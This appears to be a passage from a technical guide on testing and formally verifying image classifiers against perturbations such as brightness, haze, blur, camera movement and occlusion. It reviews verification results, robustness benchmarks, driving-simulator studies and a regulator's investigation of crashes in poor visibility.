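Scores have risen quickly since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a new policy scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the unaltered tasks. Under changes to the arm's starting pose, the new policy scored 96.2%, whereas the best policy in the original benchmark results scored 46.2%. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult.

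Running all 10,030 tasks takes time, so some researchers use a sample. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used 1,506 tasks with one attempt at each, which leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points in an overall success rate. Running the old and new versions of a policy on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison, because only tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails count. For policies built on a model called Ovis-U1, the new version alone succeeded on 71 of the tasks with an altered camera and the old version alone on 9, a split that chance would almost never produce. For policies built on Wan, another model, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence that either version is better.

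## Proving robustness over a perturbation family with few parameters

A test at 1,000 brightness settings leaves the settings in between unchecked, and a classifier can fail there. A verifier can cover the whole range at once if the engineer makes the perturbation part of the network. For a fixed image x, T(x, θ) depends only on θ, so the engineer can write it as a few extra layers and put them in front of the classifier f. The combined network

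g(θ) = f(T(x, θ))

takes the perturbation's parameters as its input and returns the class scores. A standard verifier can then try to prove that the margin is positive for every allowed θ. For a CIFAR-10 image, it searches one or two dimensions instead of 3,072. The pixel values of x become constants inside the new layers, so every test image needs its own combined network and its own proof.

### Brightness as one linear layer

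A linear layer whose only input is θ can add θ to every pixel. Its weights are all 1 and its constants are the pixel values, so its outputs are x₁ + θ, x₂ + θ, and so on. The classifier's first hidden layer computes weighted sums of these outputs, so each unit receives a straight-line function of θ. For example, a unit with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 on pixels with values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 receives 0.01 + 0.3θ.

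If θ runs from −0.1 to 0.1, this sum stays between −0.02 and 0.04. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the three pixels could move separately and the sum would run from −0.08 to 0.10, a range three times as wide. Narrower ranges leave fewer units undecided. In the two-pixel network that picks the brighter pixel, θ cancels out of both hidden units, so a verifier can prove the classifier correct for a brightness offset of any size without splitting. This works only if the verifier tracks θ through the layers, because computing a separate range for each pixel first would mean analysing the whole ball.

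Many useful perturbations are linear in one parameter, some of them after a change of variable:

| Change | New pixel value | Meaning of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset | x + θ | Added brightness |
| Brightness gain | θx | Gain |
| Exposure, with the sRGB curve | θ(x + 0.055) − 0.055 | s^(1/2.4), where s is the exposure factor |
| Haze of colour C | x + θ(C − x) | Density of the haze |
| Dirt with a known mask m and colour c | x + θm(c − x) | Opacity |
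| Contrast | 0.5 + θ(x − 0.5) | Contrast factor |
| Sideways shift of less than a pixel | x + θ(y − x), where y is the neighbouring pixel | Fraction of a pixel |

The exposure formula is slightly inaccurate for very dark tones, where the sRGB curve is a straight line. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 need clipping, which takes two ReLU units per value because clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

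Combined changes can often be written in linear form too. Dimming an image x by a gain a and then adding haze of density h gives (1 − h)ax + hC, which multiplies the two parameters together. Substituting p = (1 − h)a gives px + hC, which is linear in p and h. If a runs from 0.5 to 1 and h from 0 to 0.4, p lies between 0.5(1 − h) and 1 − h, so the allowed pairs (p, h) fill a four-sided region with two sloping sides. The smallest rectangle around that region is 75% larger and includes pairs that give images the two changes can't produce. The older file format for verification problems could not express sloping boundaries like these, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the 2026 version was designed to remove this limit.

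Blur is harder to handle because each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours, and in a Gaussian blur the weights depend on the blur's width through an exponential. An engineer can use the weights as the parameters instead, but even a 3 × 3 grid of weights has nine. Blending the image with one fixed blurred copy needs only one parameter, but a half-and-half blend does not look the same as a milder blur.

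### The two-unit network on a line

Restricting perturbations to one direction can greatly change how far an input can safely move. The network with margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a robust radius of 1.25 in ℓ∞ distance around (0, 0). If only the second input can change, the allowed inputs are (0, t), so h₁ = ReLU(t) and h₂ = ReLU(−t), which add up to |t|. The margin is then 2.5 − |t|, and the classifier is safe up to |t| = 2.5, twice the robust radius.

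The bounds are also tighter. For t between −r and r, the triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (r + t)/2 and h₂ ≤ (r − t)/2. These add up to r, so the margin is at least 2.5 − r, which is its exact minimum. On the full ball, the same relaxation without splitting could prove robustness only for radii below 0.833.

The result holds only for this line. Along the line (t, 0), both units switch on when t is positive, and the margin is 2.5 − 2t, which reaches zero at t = 1.25.

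### Exact answers along a line

With one parameter, an engineer may not need bounds at all. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an algorithm called ExactLine, which splits a line segment into pieces on which the network is linear. For a ReLU network it works like this:

1. Compute the input to each first-layer unit at both ends of the segment. Where the two signs differ, mark the point in between at which the input is zero.
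2. Between neighbouring marks, the first layer's output changes along a straight line, so the inputs to the second layer do too. Find their zero points in the same way, piece by piece.
3. Repeat this for each remaining layer.

For example, suppose a first-layer unit's input is 3 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 4, so it is zero at t = 3. If a second-layer unit's input is 2 at t = 0, −1 at t = 3 and 1 at t = 4, it is zero at t = 2 and t = 3.5. The marks are now 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. Checking the second unit only at t = 0 and t = 4, where its input is positive, would miss that it switches off between t = 2 and t = 3.5.

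Every class score changes linearly on each final piece, so the lowest margin on a piece is at one of its ends. Running the network at the ends of every piece therefore gives the exact lowest margin for the whole range.

The cost depends on the number of pieces, which can grow quickly with each added parameter. With two parameters the pieces are polygons, and with three they are solids. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the maximum is:

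| Free parameters | Most linear pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 167 million |
| 4 | 42 billion |

Branch and bound avoids most of these pieces, but it faces similar growth when it splits the parameter ranges.

### Haze, contrast and blur

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest amount of haze, contrast change or blur that makes a classifier fail. They used CIFAR-10 and seven classes of German speed-limit signs. They tested all three changes but ran the verifier Marabou only on haze, using 30 images from each dataset. For these proofs they used their smallest networks, which were 82% and 85% accurate on the signs and less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10.

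With clipping units, a verifier could also have handled their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε). Although ε appears in the denominator, setting θ = 1/(1 − ε) turns the formula into the one for contrast in the table above.

For each of the 30 signs, the verifier and the tests gave the same haze limit. For one CIFAR-10 image, a truck, the tests gave a limit of 0.365, but the verifier found an error at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as an automobile at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18, and misclassified it again at 0.365. The tests used a binary search that started at 0.5 and, after a correct classification at 0.25, never tried a smaller value. Testing in steps of 0.05 up from zero would have found the error at 0.1.

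The proofs also show that the network that is more robust over a norm ball can be less robust to haze. For one sign, the ℓ∞ limit was 0.002 on the first network and 0.006 on the second, but the first tolerated more haze, 0.623 compared with 0.525. For another sign, the ℓ∞ limits were equal, but the first network tolerated twice as much haze. Paterson and colleagues selected these examples, which therefore don't show how often the two rankings disagree.

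One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze in the tests. At a haze density of 1, every image becomes the same flat colour, and both of the larger convolutional networks happened to assign that colour to this class. A proof of robustness up to full haze could therefore be correct for such a sign but worthless, because nobody could read the sign at that density.

### A wildfire detector with one and four parameters

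Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest industrial trial of this approach in *veriFIRE*, working with Elbit Systems on an airborne detector that looks for new fires in infrared images. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second, with 92,481 parameters, scores a 25 × 25 pixel crop from two consecutive frames, and a score above a threshold τ raises the alarm. The researchers verified the second network with α,β-CROWN.

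Their first property concerns the fire's intensity. They add a fire pattern, multiplied by α, to the second frame of a real background without a fire. As α rises from 1 to 2, the score should never fall below its value at α = 1. One linear layer produces all these images, with the fire pattern as its weights and the background as its constants.

The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the camera's optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel and on a blur width that varies between sensors. The fire's intensity is the fourth parameter, and the score has to stay at or above τ for every combination of the four.

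| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | One CPU | One GPU |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

Every intensity query finished within five minutes, whereas most blur queries reached their four-hour limit. The paper reports 1,698 blur queries in its description of the setup, but its blur results add up to 2,011, the same number as for intensity.

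The paper also gives an average of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries, which is much too low because it divides the total time for the solved queries by all 2,011 queries, counting each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or three hours, and the total to about 260 days on one GPU.

The 877 intensity counterexamples show that a stronger fire can get a lower score, but not that the classifier misses it, because the score may still be well above τ. The property also has no slack at α = 1, where the two scores are equal, so a tiny dip just above that point counts as a violation. A proof of the property does not show that the score always rises with intensity, because the score could climb and then drop back part of the way. An engineer who mainly cares about missed fires could keep the same linear layer and check whether the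 score stays above τ.

Refaeli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the blur queries to the number of parameters and the structure of the property. Both probably matter, but the experiment can't separate their effects. The blur query puts a second neural network with 256 hidden units in front of the detector, whereas the intensity query adds only a linear layer. A query with four parameters that enter linearly might be much easier to solve than the blur query.

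The verifier found counterexamples to the blur property in 44 seconds on average, whereas proofs took more than two hours. Many of the undecided cases may therefore be safe but need more time to prove. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to identify problematic backgrounds and choose new training data. When the verifier times out, they adjust the parameter ranges or the verifier's settings.

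### When a trained network replaces the real perturbation

The sensor's manufacturer supplied the blur function as a nonlinear simulation, which current verifiers can't process. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network to approximate it and put that network in front of the detector. On settings held out from training, the network's error stayed below the sensor's noise floor, and they concluded it was negligible.

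The proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The verifier covers the patches that the imitation produces, and real patches differ slightly from them. Even a difference smaller than the noise can change the detector's output, because the verified property doesn't include noise. The held-out settings are also only a sample, so the imitation's error could be larger between them.

One could close the gap in two steps. The first is to find a bound δ on the error in each of the patch's 25 values at every setting. If the parameters are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest error on a grid is 0.001, every setting is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, then δ = 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002. With four parameters, such a grid needs about 100 million points. The second step is to add a separate input between −δ and δ to each value and run the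 verifier again. A proof would then cover the manufacturer's function, but the query would have 29 free inputs, and most queries with four already timed out.

Counterexamples are easier to check, because anyone with the manufacturer's simulation can run it at the reported setting and see whether the detector still fails. Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying the imitation to future work.

The gap can be wider when a trained network generates the whole image. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a generator on driving-simulator images, some with altered brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur. They connect it to the network that controls the car, so that α,β-CROWN searches over the generator's few inputs. A proof covers only generated images, in which every pixel can differ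 from what a camera would record, whereas the wildfire detector's error is confined to 25 pixels.

### Camera movement

When a camera turns or moves, the image of a flat object such as a traffic sign changes according to a homography, a formula that maps each point in one view to a point in the other. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this formula to verify classifiers against camera movement. No single linear layer can represent how the pixel values change with the camera's angle, because each pixel takes its value from a point that moves across the original picture as the angle grows, so the pixel may go from black to white to grey.

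Their method encloses each pixel's curve between straight lines:

1. Split the range of angles into two parts, sample the pixel's value in each part, and fit one line below the samples and one above.
2. Calculate how fast the value can change with the angle, and use this to limit how far the curve could cross a line between samples.
3. Move the lines outwards by that amount, so that they are true bounds.
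4. Give the lines for all pixels to a verifier, with the angle as their shared input.

The second step uses simple arithmetic. For example, if a quantity is 0.2 at 0° and 0.4 at 1° and changes by at most 0.5 per degree, it can't exceed (0.2 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.55 between those angles.

Durand and colleagues ran the method on 100 images from each of three datasets, with networks from the verification competition. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved robustness.

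| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Along the x axis, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Along the y axis, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Along the z axis, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks may withstand some camera movements even though they scored 0%. The verifier timed out on 178 queries. In the others, it may have found images that no camera could take, because each pixel can vary independently between its two lines. The calculation also allowed an error of 0.01 in placing the lines, which typically leaves a gap of about 2.5 brightness steps on either side of the curve. If these are the binarised networks that no tool could prove safe on any ball in 2026, a result of 0% was likely for any camera movement and is weak evidence about ordinary sign classifiers.

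Some of the ranges may also be too wide. On MNIST, the share of images proved robust fell from 76% for yaw angles up to 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues report that their yaw formula fails only at angles of 72° or more, which suggests that a 10° turn moves the picture sideways by at least a quarter of its width. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so that is at least seven pixels, enough to push part of the digit out of the frame.

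They also verified a runway-visibility classifier for pilots, which had no robustness training. They proved robustness for 16% of test images under camera movements of up to 10 cm, and for 1% under rotations of up to 1°. Moving the camera 10 cm hardly changes the view of a distant runway, so either the network is very sensitive to small pixel changes or the bounds are too loose to be useful here.

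### Competition problems with few inputs

The 2026 verification competition included several networks in which a generator or similar front end leaves only a few inputs free. α,β-CROWN solved 191 of the 192 problems in the first four rows of this table, a much better record than on full balls:

| Benchmark | Free inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with a learned shear | 8 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
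| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign detector | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Indoor camera movement (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The shear benchmark puts a trained generator in front of a digit classifier. Its network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them presumably hold the fixed image, which leaves eight to vary. Six tools solved all 72 problems. The baseline tool SuperSimple solved 61 without splitting, so most of these problems are easy.

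The networks that generate images of a vehicle have up to 68 million parameters, which suggests that network size matters less when there are only five free inputs, but the proposers also kept the range of each input small. The traffic-sign detector has two free inputs, and four tools settled all 39 of its problems. More than two thirds of the answers were counterexamples, so having few free inputs did not make the detector robust. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it's unclear what the two inputs control.

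The 99% success rate on MetaRoom applies only to camera movements of about 0.00001 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turns of 0.00025°, and no robot can hold its camera that still. The inputs are also pixel values rather than the camera's position. The proposers rendered the scene over the range of movement, recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and let all 5,376 values vary separately between those limits. The six counterexamples may therefore be images that no camera movement produces, but the 93 proofs remain valid for the real movements.

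### Occlusion and worst-case hardness

Few parameters often make verification much faster, but they do not remove the worst-case hardness. A patch covering part of an image is a good test case. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, encode a rectangular patch as four layers and pass the combined network to Marabou. For a patch that starts at column a and is w pixels wide, the share of column i that it covers is

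c = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − w)).

A patch one pixel wide at a = 1.5 covers half of column 1 and half of column 2. A similar formula gives r, the covered share of each row. The layers then compute s = ReLU(c + r − 1) for each pixel and blend the patch's colour μ into the image with x' = x + s(μ − x).

This encoding is exact when the patch lines up with the pixels, but it understates the patch's coverage at many positions in between. A one-pixel patch halfway between pixels in both directions covers a quarter of each of four pixels. The formula gives s = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 for all four, so the patch disappears. The true share is the product cr, which is never smaller than c + r − 1, but a ReLU network can't compute a product exactly. A classifier can therefore be proved robust under this encoding and still fail on a real patch.

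If a patch moves only in whole pixels, every position can be tested without a verifier. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 28 × 28 digit in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second can try them all in 0.6 seconds. Guo and colleagues' verifier took an average of 113 seconds for a patch of this size on a network with 600 hidden units. Their method is more useful when each pixel under the patch can also change by its own amount, because there are then too many possible images to enumerate. For a 5 × 5 patch, they proved 25 of 30 digits robust to changes of up to 0.05, and eight robust to changes of up to 0.4.

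Guo and colleagues also state that verifying robustness to a patch of one colour is NP-complete, but their proof has a gap. They join the patch layers and the classifier into one ReLU network, so checking it is an instance of the general verification problem, which is NP-complete. This shows only that verifying robustness to occlusion is no harder than the general problem. To prove hardness, they would have to convert a problem already known to be NP-hard into an occlusion problem.

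Checking robustness to a patch's position can't be NP-hard for whole-pixel positions unless P = NP, since there are at most as many positions as pixels and the classifier can be run on each one. For positions between pixels, the difficulty depends on the depth of the network. If the number of layers is fixed, the region-by-region algorithm takes polynomial time because the patch's position has only two coordinates.

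The problem is hard if the number of layers can grow, even for an image of two white pixels side by side. As a black one-pixel patch slides from the first pixel to the second, the first pixel's value rises steadily from 0 to 1. The classifier can feed that value into any network with one input, and Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that exact verification of deep networks is hard even with one input.

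Letting every pixel under the patch change independently makes the problem hard for shallow networks too. If the patch covers the whole image and each pixel can change by up to ε, the set of allowed images is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

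## Whether passing the tests predicts performance in the field

A passed test or a proof over a perturbation family covers only the images that T(x, θ) produces. An engineer who relies on either assumes that a classifier that works in simulated fog will also work in real fog. Checking this requires running the same classifiers on simulated and real changes and comparing the results.

### Altered photographs and new photographs

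*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of synthetic and natural tests. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, which required about a billion predictions. The synthetic conditions altered existing photographs with 38 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, with artistic styles, or with gradient attacks. The natural conditions used unaltered images from new sources. ImageNetV2 repeats the process used to collect ImageNet's test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two sets of video frames test whether a network's answer stays the same from one frame to the next.

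Better networks tend to do better on every test set, which makes raw accuracy a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of a network that falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on new photographs, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on both sets but loses much more. They therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

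Here acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(a) is the accuracy on the new photographs expected of an ordinary network with standard accuracy a. If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 70% on the new photographs, and those with 90% usually reach 80%, the first network in the example has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second has −4.

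Most methods for making networks robust gave no effective robustness on the new photographs, and a network's score on synthetic changes at best weakly predicted its score on natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several of the natural test sets. The gains were small, at most about two points on the sets of new photographs, and one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected.

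The results on video frames were more encouraging. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame within ten frames of a chosen one. Networks trained against norm-ball attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, so resistance to tiny crafted changes did carry over to small real ones. But this training also lowers accuracy, and ResNet-50 networks trained this way were still less accurate than the same network without it, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 points on the second.

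These results show that a good score on synthetic corruptions does not measure robustness in general, but they leave open whether a targeted test is useful, for example whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. Photographs in ObjectNet differ from ImageNet's in their scenes and backgrounds, and none of the synthetic conditions simulated those differences. There is little reason to expect a network that copes with simulated fog to recognise a chair in an unfamiliar room.

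### Benchmarks that the training data has caught up with

ImageNet-C, which many of these comparisons use, is a 2019 set of photographs altered with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage at five strengths. A good score used to suggest that a network could handle changes absent from its training data, because ImageNet's training images were mostly clean.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this no longer works for networks trained on pictures from the web. Web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images, and the researchers easily found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in one of them, LAION-400M. They built a replacement from six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one brightens and darkens alternate squares of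 a grid. The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, which gives 131,040 images.

Across 58 networks, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60% and fell little as the corruptions grew stronger, while accuracy on LAION-C was lower and fell steeply. LAION-C also separates networks better. Among nine networks trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on other common benchmarks.

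Some of the difficulty comes from images that are hard for anyone to recognize. Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard network could only guess. In 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people, the best networks clearly beat the best person on three distortions and performed similarly on the other three, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

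A high score on blur is still evidence that the van's classifier can read blurred pictures, whether it learned to do so from web pictures or in some other way. But an engineer can no longer use ImageNet-C to infer how the classifier will react to a change that was missing from its training. LAION-C is better suited to that question, but it can't estimate the error rate on the road because it uses distortions, such as turning the image into a mosaic, that a windscreen doesn't produce.

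### From image filters to simulated weather

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared simple filters with more realistic weather. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature, kept 32, and applied them to two networks: SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street scene, and DAVE-2, which steers and sets the speed. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five perturbation strengths in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

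The segmentation score in the table is the area where the predicted and true regions of each object class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes. The driving columns give the share of runs that reached the end of the road.

| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Driving, Udacity | Driving, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
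| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Every category of perturbation exposed failures, although some individual perturbations, such as the zigzag lines, caused none. The larger problem for predicting performance is that the perturbations ranked differently in the two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The snow filter was among the most damaging changes in Udacity and nearly harmless in Donkey Car, while contrast was the other way round. The driving network had the same architecture in both simulators, but Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it separately for each. An engineer should not assume that a result that differs between simulators will hold on a road.

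They then trained both networks further on perturbed images and tested them in weather that the simulation software rendered as part of the scene.

| Weather | Segmentation before | Segmentation after | Driving before | Driving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | not tested | not tested | 35% | 78% |

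Some of this gain probably did not come from the perturbations, because the extra training also used new streets and roads, and both networks improved in clear weather too. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare the retrained networks only with the originals, not with networks trained on the same new scenes without perturbations. But the gains were much larger in fog and rain than in clear weather, so the perturbations very likely helped.

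The training perturbations included fog and snow filters, so rendered fog and snow were not entirely new to the networks. Rain is the better test because the training perturbations included no rain filter, and both networks still improved a great deal. The largest gain in the paper is from 5% to 85%, in dark, overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The other success rates match the listed failures out of 14 roads, and seven failures out of 14 would give 50%.

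All of this weather was simulated. The experiment supports the claim that training on crude filters prepares a network for a better simulation, which is encouraging, but it does not show whether that training helps with real images taken through a wet windscreen.

### Recordings in real rain

The *SensorRainFall* dataset can be used to study that last step. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2026) describes how a vehicle with cameras, radar and laser sensors recorded objects on a test road in Virginia in clear and rainy weather, by daylight, under streetlights and at night. The dataset includes each object's true distance and its outline in the image.

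The paper uses the recordings to measure the greatest distance at which a network detects an object reliably. Detection counts as reliable if it reaches a minimum quality with at least a minimum probability, and the final score averages the distance over several choices of these two thresholds. This measure showed differences between weather and lighting conditions that the usual detection scores did not. It is also easier to relate to an accident. If rain cut the reliable distance from 60 m to 35 m, a van at 50 km/h would have 1.8 seconds less to react.

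Recordings like these allow a direct check of a rain function:

1. Add simulated rain to the clear recordings and run the network on them.
2. Run the same network on the rainy recordings, at the same distances and in the same light.
3. Compare the error rates, and then compare which objects the network misses.

Suppose the simulation predicts errors on 2% of signs, but the network misreads 50 of 1,000 independently recorded signs in real rain. The true rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%, so the simulated rain is too mild. The third step matters even when the error rates agree. Simulated and real rain could each cause 5% errors, but on entirely different signs. The agreement would then be a coincidence and might disappear with the next version of the network.

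An engineer who adjusts the rain function until the rates match has fitted it to one network and a few rainy days. The match needs confirming on new recordings, preferably with a second network.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Regulators have found that ordinary visibility problems can cause a widely used driver-assistance system to fail. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. NHTSA cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

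By March 2026 the number of crashes had risen to nine. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system relies only on cameras and has a function that is meant to detect when their view is too poor. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this function did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

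NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, and in August it gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of them, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. By early December 2026 there was no news of a recall or of the investigation closing.

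Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA does not state how far these cars drove in glare or fog, and human drivers crash in such conditions too. NHTSA also does not say whether Tesla had simulated these conditions, so its findings can't show that a simulated test gave a wrong prediction. They are more useful as a guide to what a test should include. The alleged defect is that the system failed to detect when conditions exceeded its limits and to warn the driver in time. The dense fog row of the van's test plan requires such a warning, so a test of that row has to measure both whether the warning comes and how early.

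### Causes that nobody put on the list

A perturbation list can omit a change that later causes an accident, and testing the listed changes cannot reveal the omission. Engineers can estimate the size of this gap from field records by investigating each failure, naming its cause and counting the causes that have come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is roughly that count divided by the total number of failures. If 12 of 200 investigated failures each have a cause that appears nowhere else among them, the chance is about 6%.

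Checking whether the tests predict field performance requires vehicles to record the classifier's failures. A change that affects one sign in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among about 300,000 signs. A fleet of 100 vans that each pass 500 signs a day would pass that many in six days, but that is too many to check by hand. The vans could save images when the classifier's prediction changes as the van approaches a sign, or when the prediction contradicts a map. Neither rule catches an error that is the same in every frame and agrees with an outdated map, so engineers should also inspect a random sample of images.

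Poor records can make the list look more complete than it is. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A system that does not detect glare is also unlikely to label a crash as glare-related.

Engineers should add each new cause to the test list with a measured range, and rerun the whole list after any retraining. These additions will always come too late to prevent the first accident of each kind, so for changes that could cause a fatal accident, the van also needs protection that doesn't depend on the list, such as a second type of sensor or a lower speed when the images look unlike anything in the training data.

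### Training on the tested perturbations

A developer can raise a test score by training on the perturbations the test uses. Li and colleagues trained a large network on more than 336,000 images with LAION-C's distortions to measure how much this can raise the score.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted segments and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
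| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Retraining the network raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 99%. Li and colleagues retrained it to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. They think the retrained network probably relies on features that people would not use, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

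*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) examined how far such gains extend to other corruptions. The method places image changes in a feature space, where similar changes lie close together, and measures the distance from the training changes to each test corruption. Networks did better on corruptions that were closer to the training changes. Several training methods that had raised scores on ImageNet-C did much worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the benchmark. This fits the earlier finding by Laugros and colleagues that their network gained almost nothing on noise when they left noise out of its training.

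Training on the tested changes is still worthwhile if the van will encounter them, since a classifier that has learned to read signs through dust is better at its job. But the higher score is not evidence of how well the classifier will handle water drops or a cracked lens.

An engineer can get that evidence by reserving some perturbations for testing. These should differ in kind from the training perturbations, so another type of noise is a poor choice for a network trained on Gaussian noise. For the van, the engineer could train on brightness, dirt and shifts, and test on water drops, moving shadows and flare. The improvement that Lambertenghi and colleagues found in rain shows that a network can pass such a test.

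Held-out perturbations provide weaker evidence as the team reuses them to make decisions. If the team picks the best of 20 versions of the classifier by their scores on water drops, the winning score is no longer independent evidence, even though no water drops appeared in the training data. Using a fresh set of perturbations for the final check, which the developers see only once, avoids this. After that check, the team can train the classifier that goes into the vans on all the perturbations, but the held-out score then applies only to the earlier version.

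### Attackers who choose something else

An attacker who knows which changes were tested can pick one that wasn't. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts.

They trained 48 networks against different attacks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against eight attacks. Six of these served as unforeseen attacks for networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes: crafted fog, snow, warping, compression damage, striped noise and ℓ1 changes. The score for each attack is

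100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on that attack achieves).

A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as networks trained for that attack. The table shows the results for networks trained on increasingly large ℓ∞ changes, with ε evidently measured in brightness steps.

| ε in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
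|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
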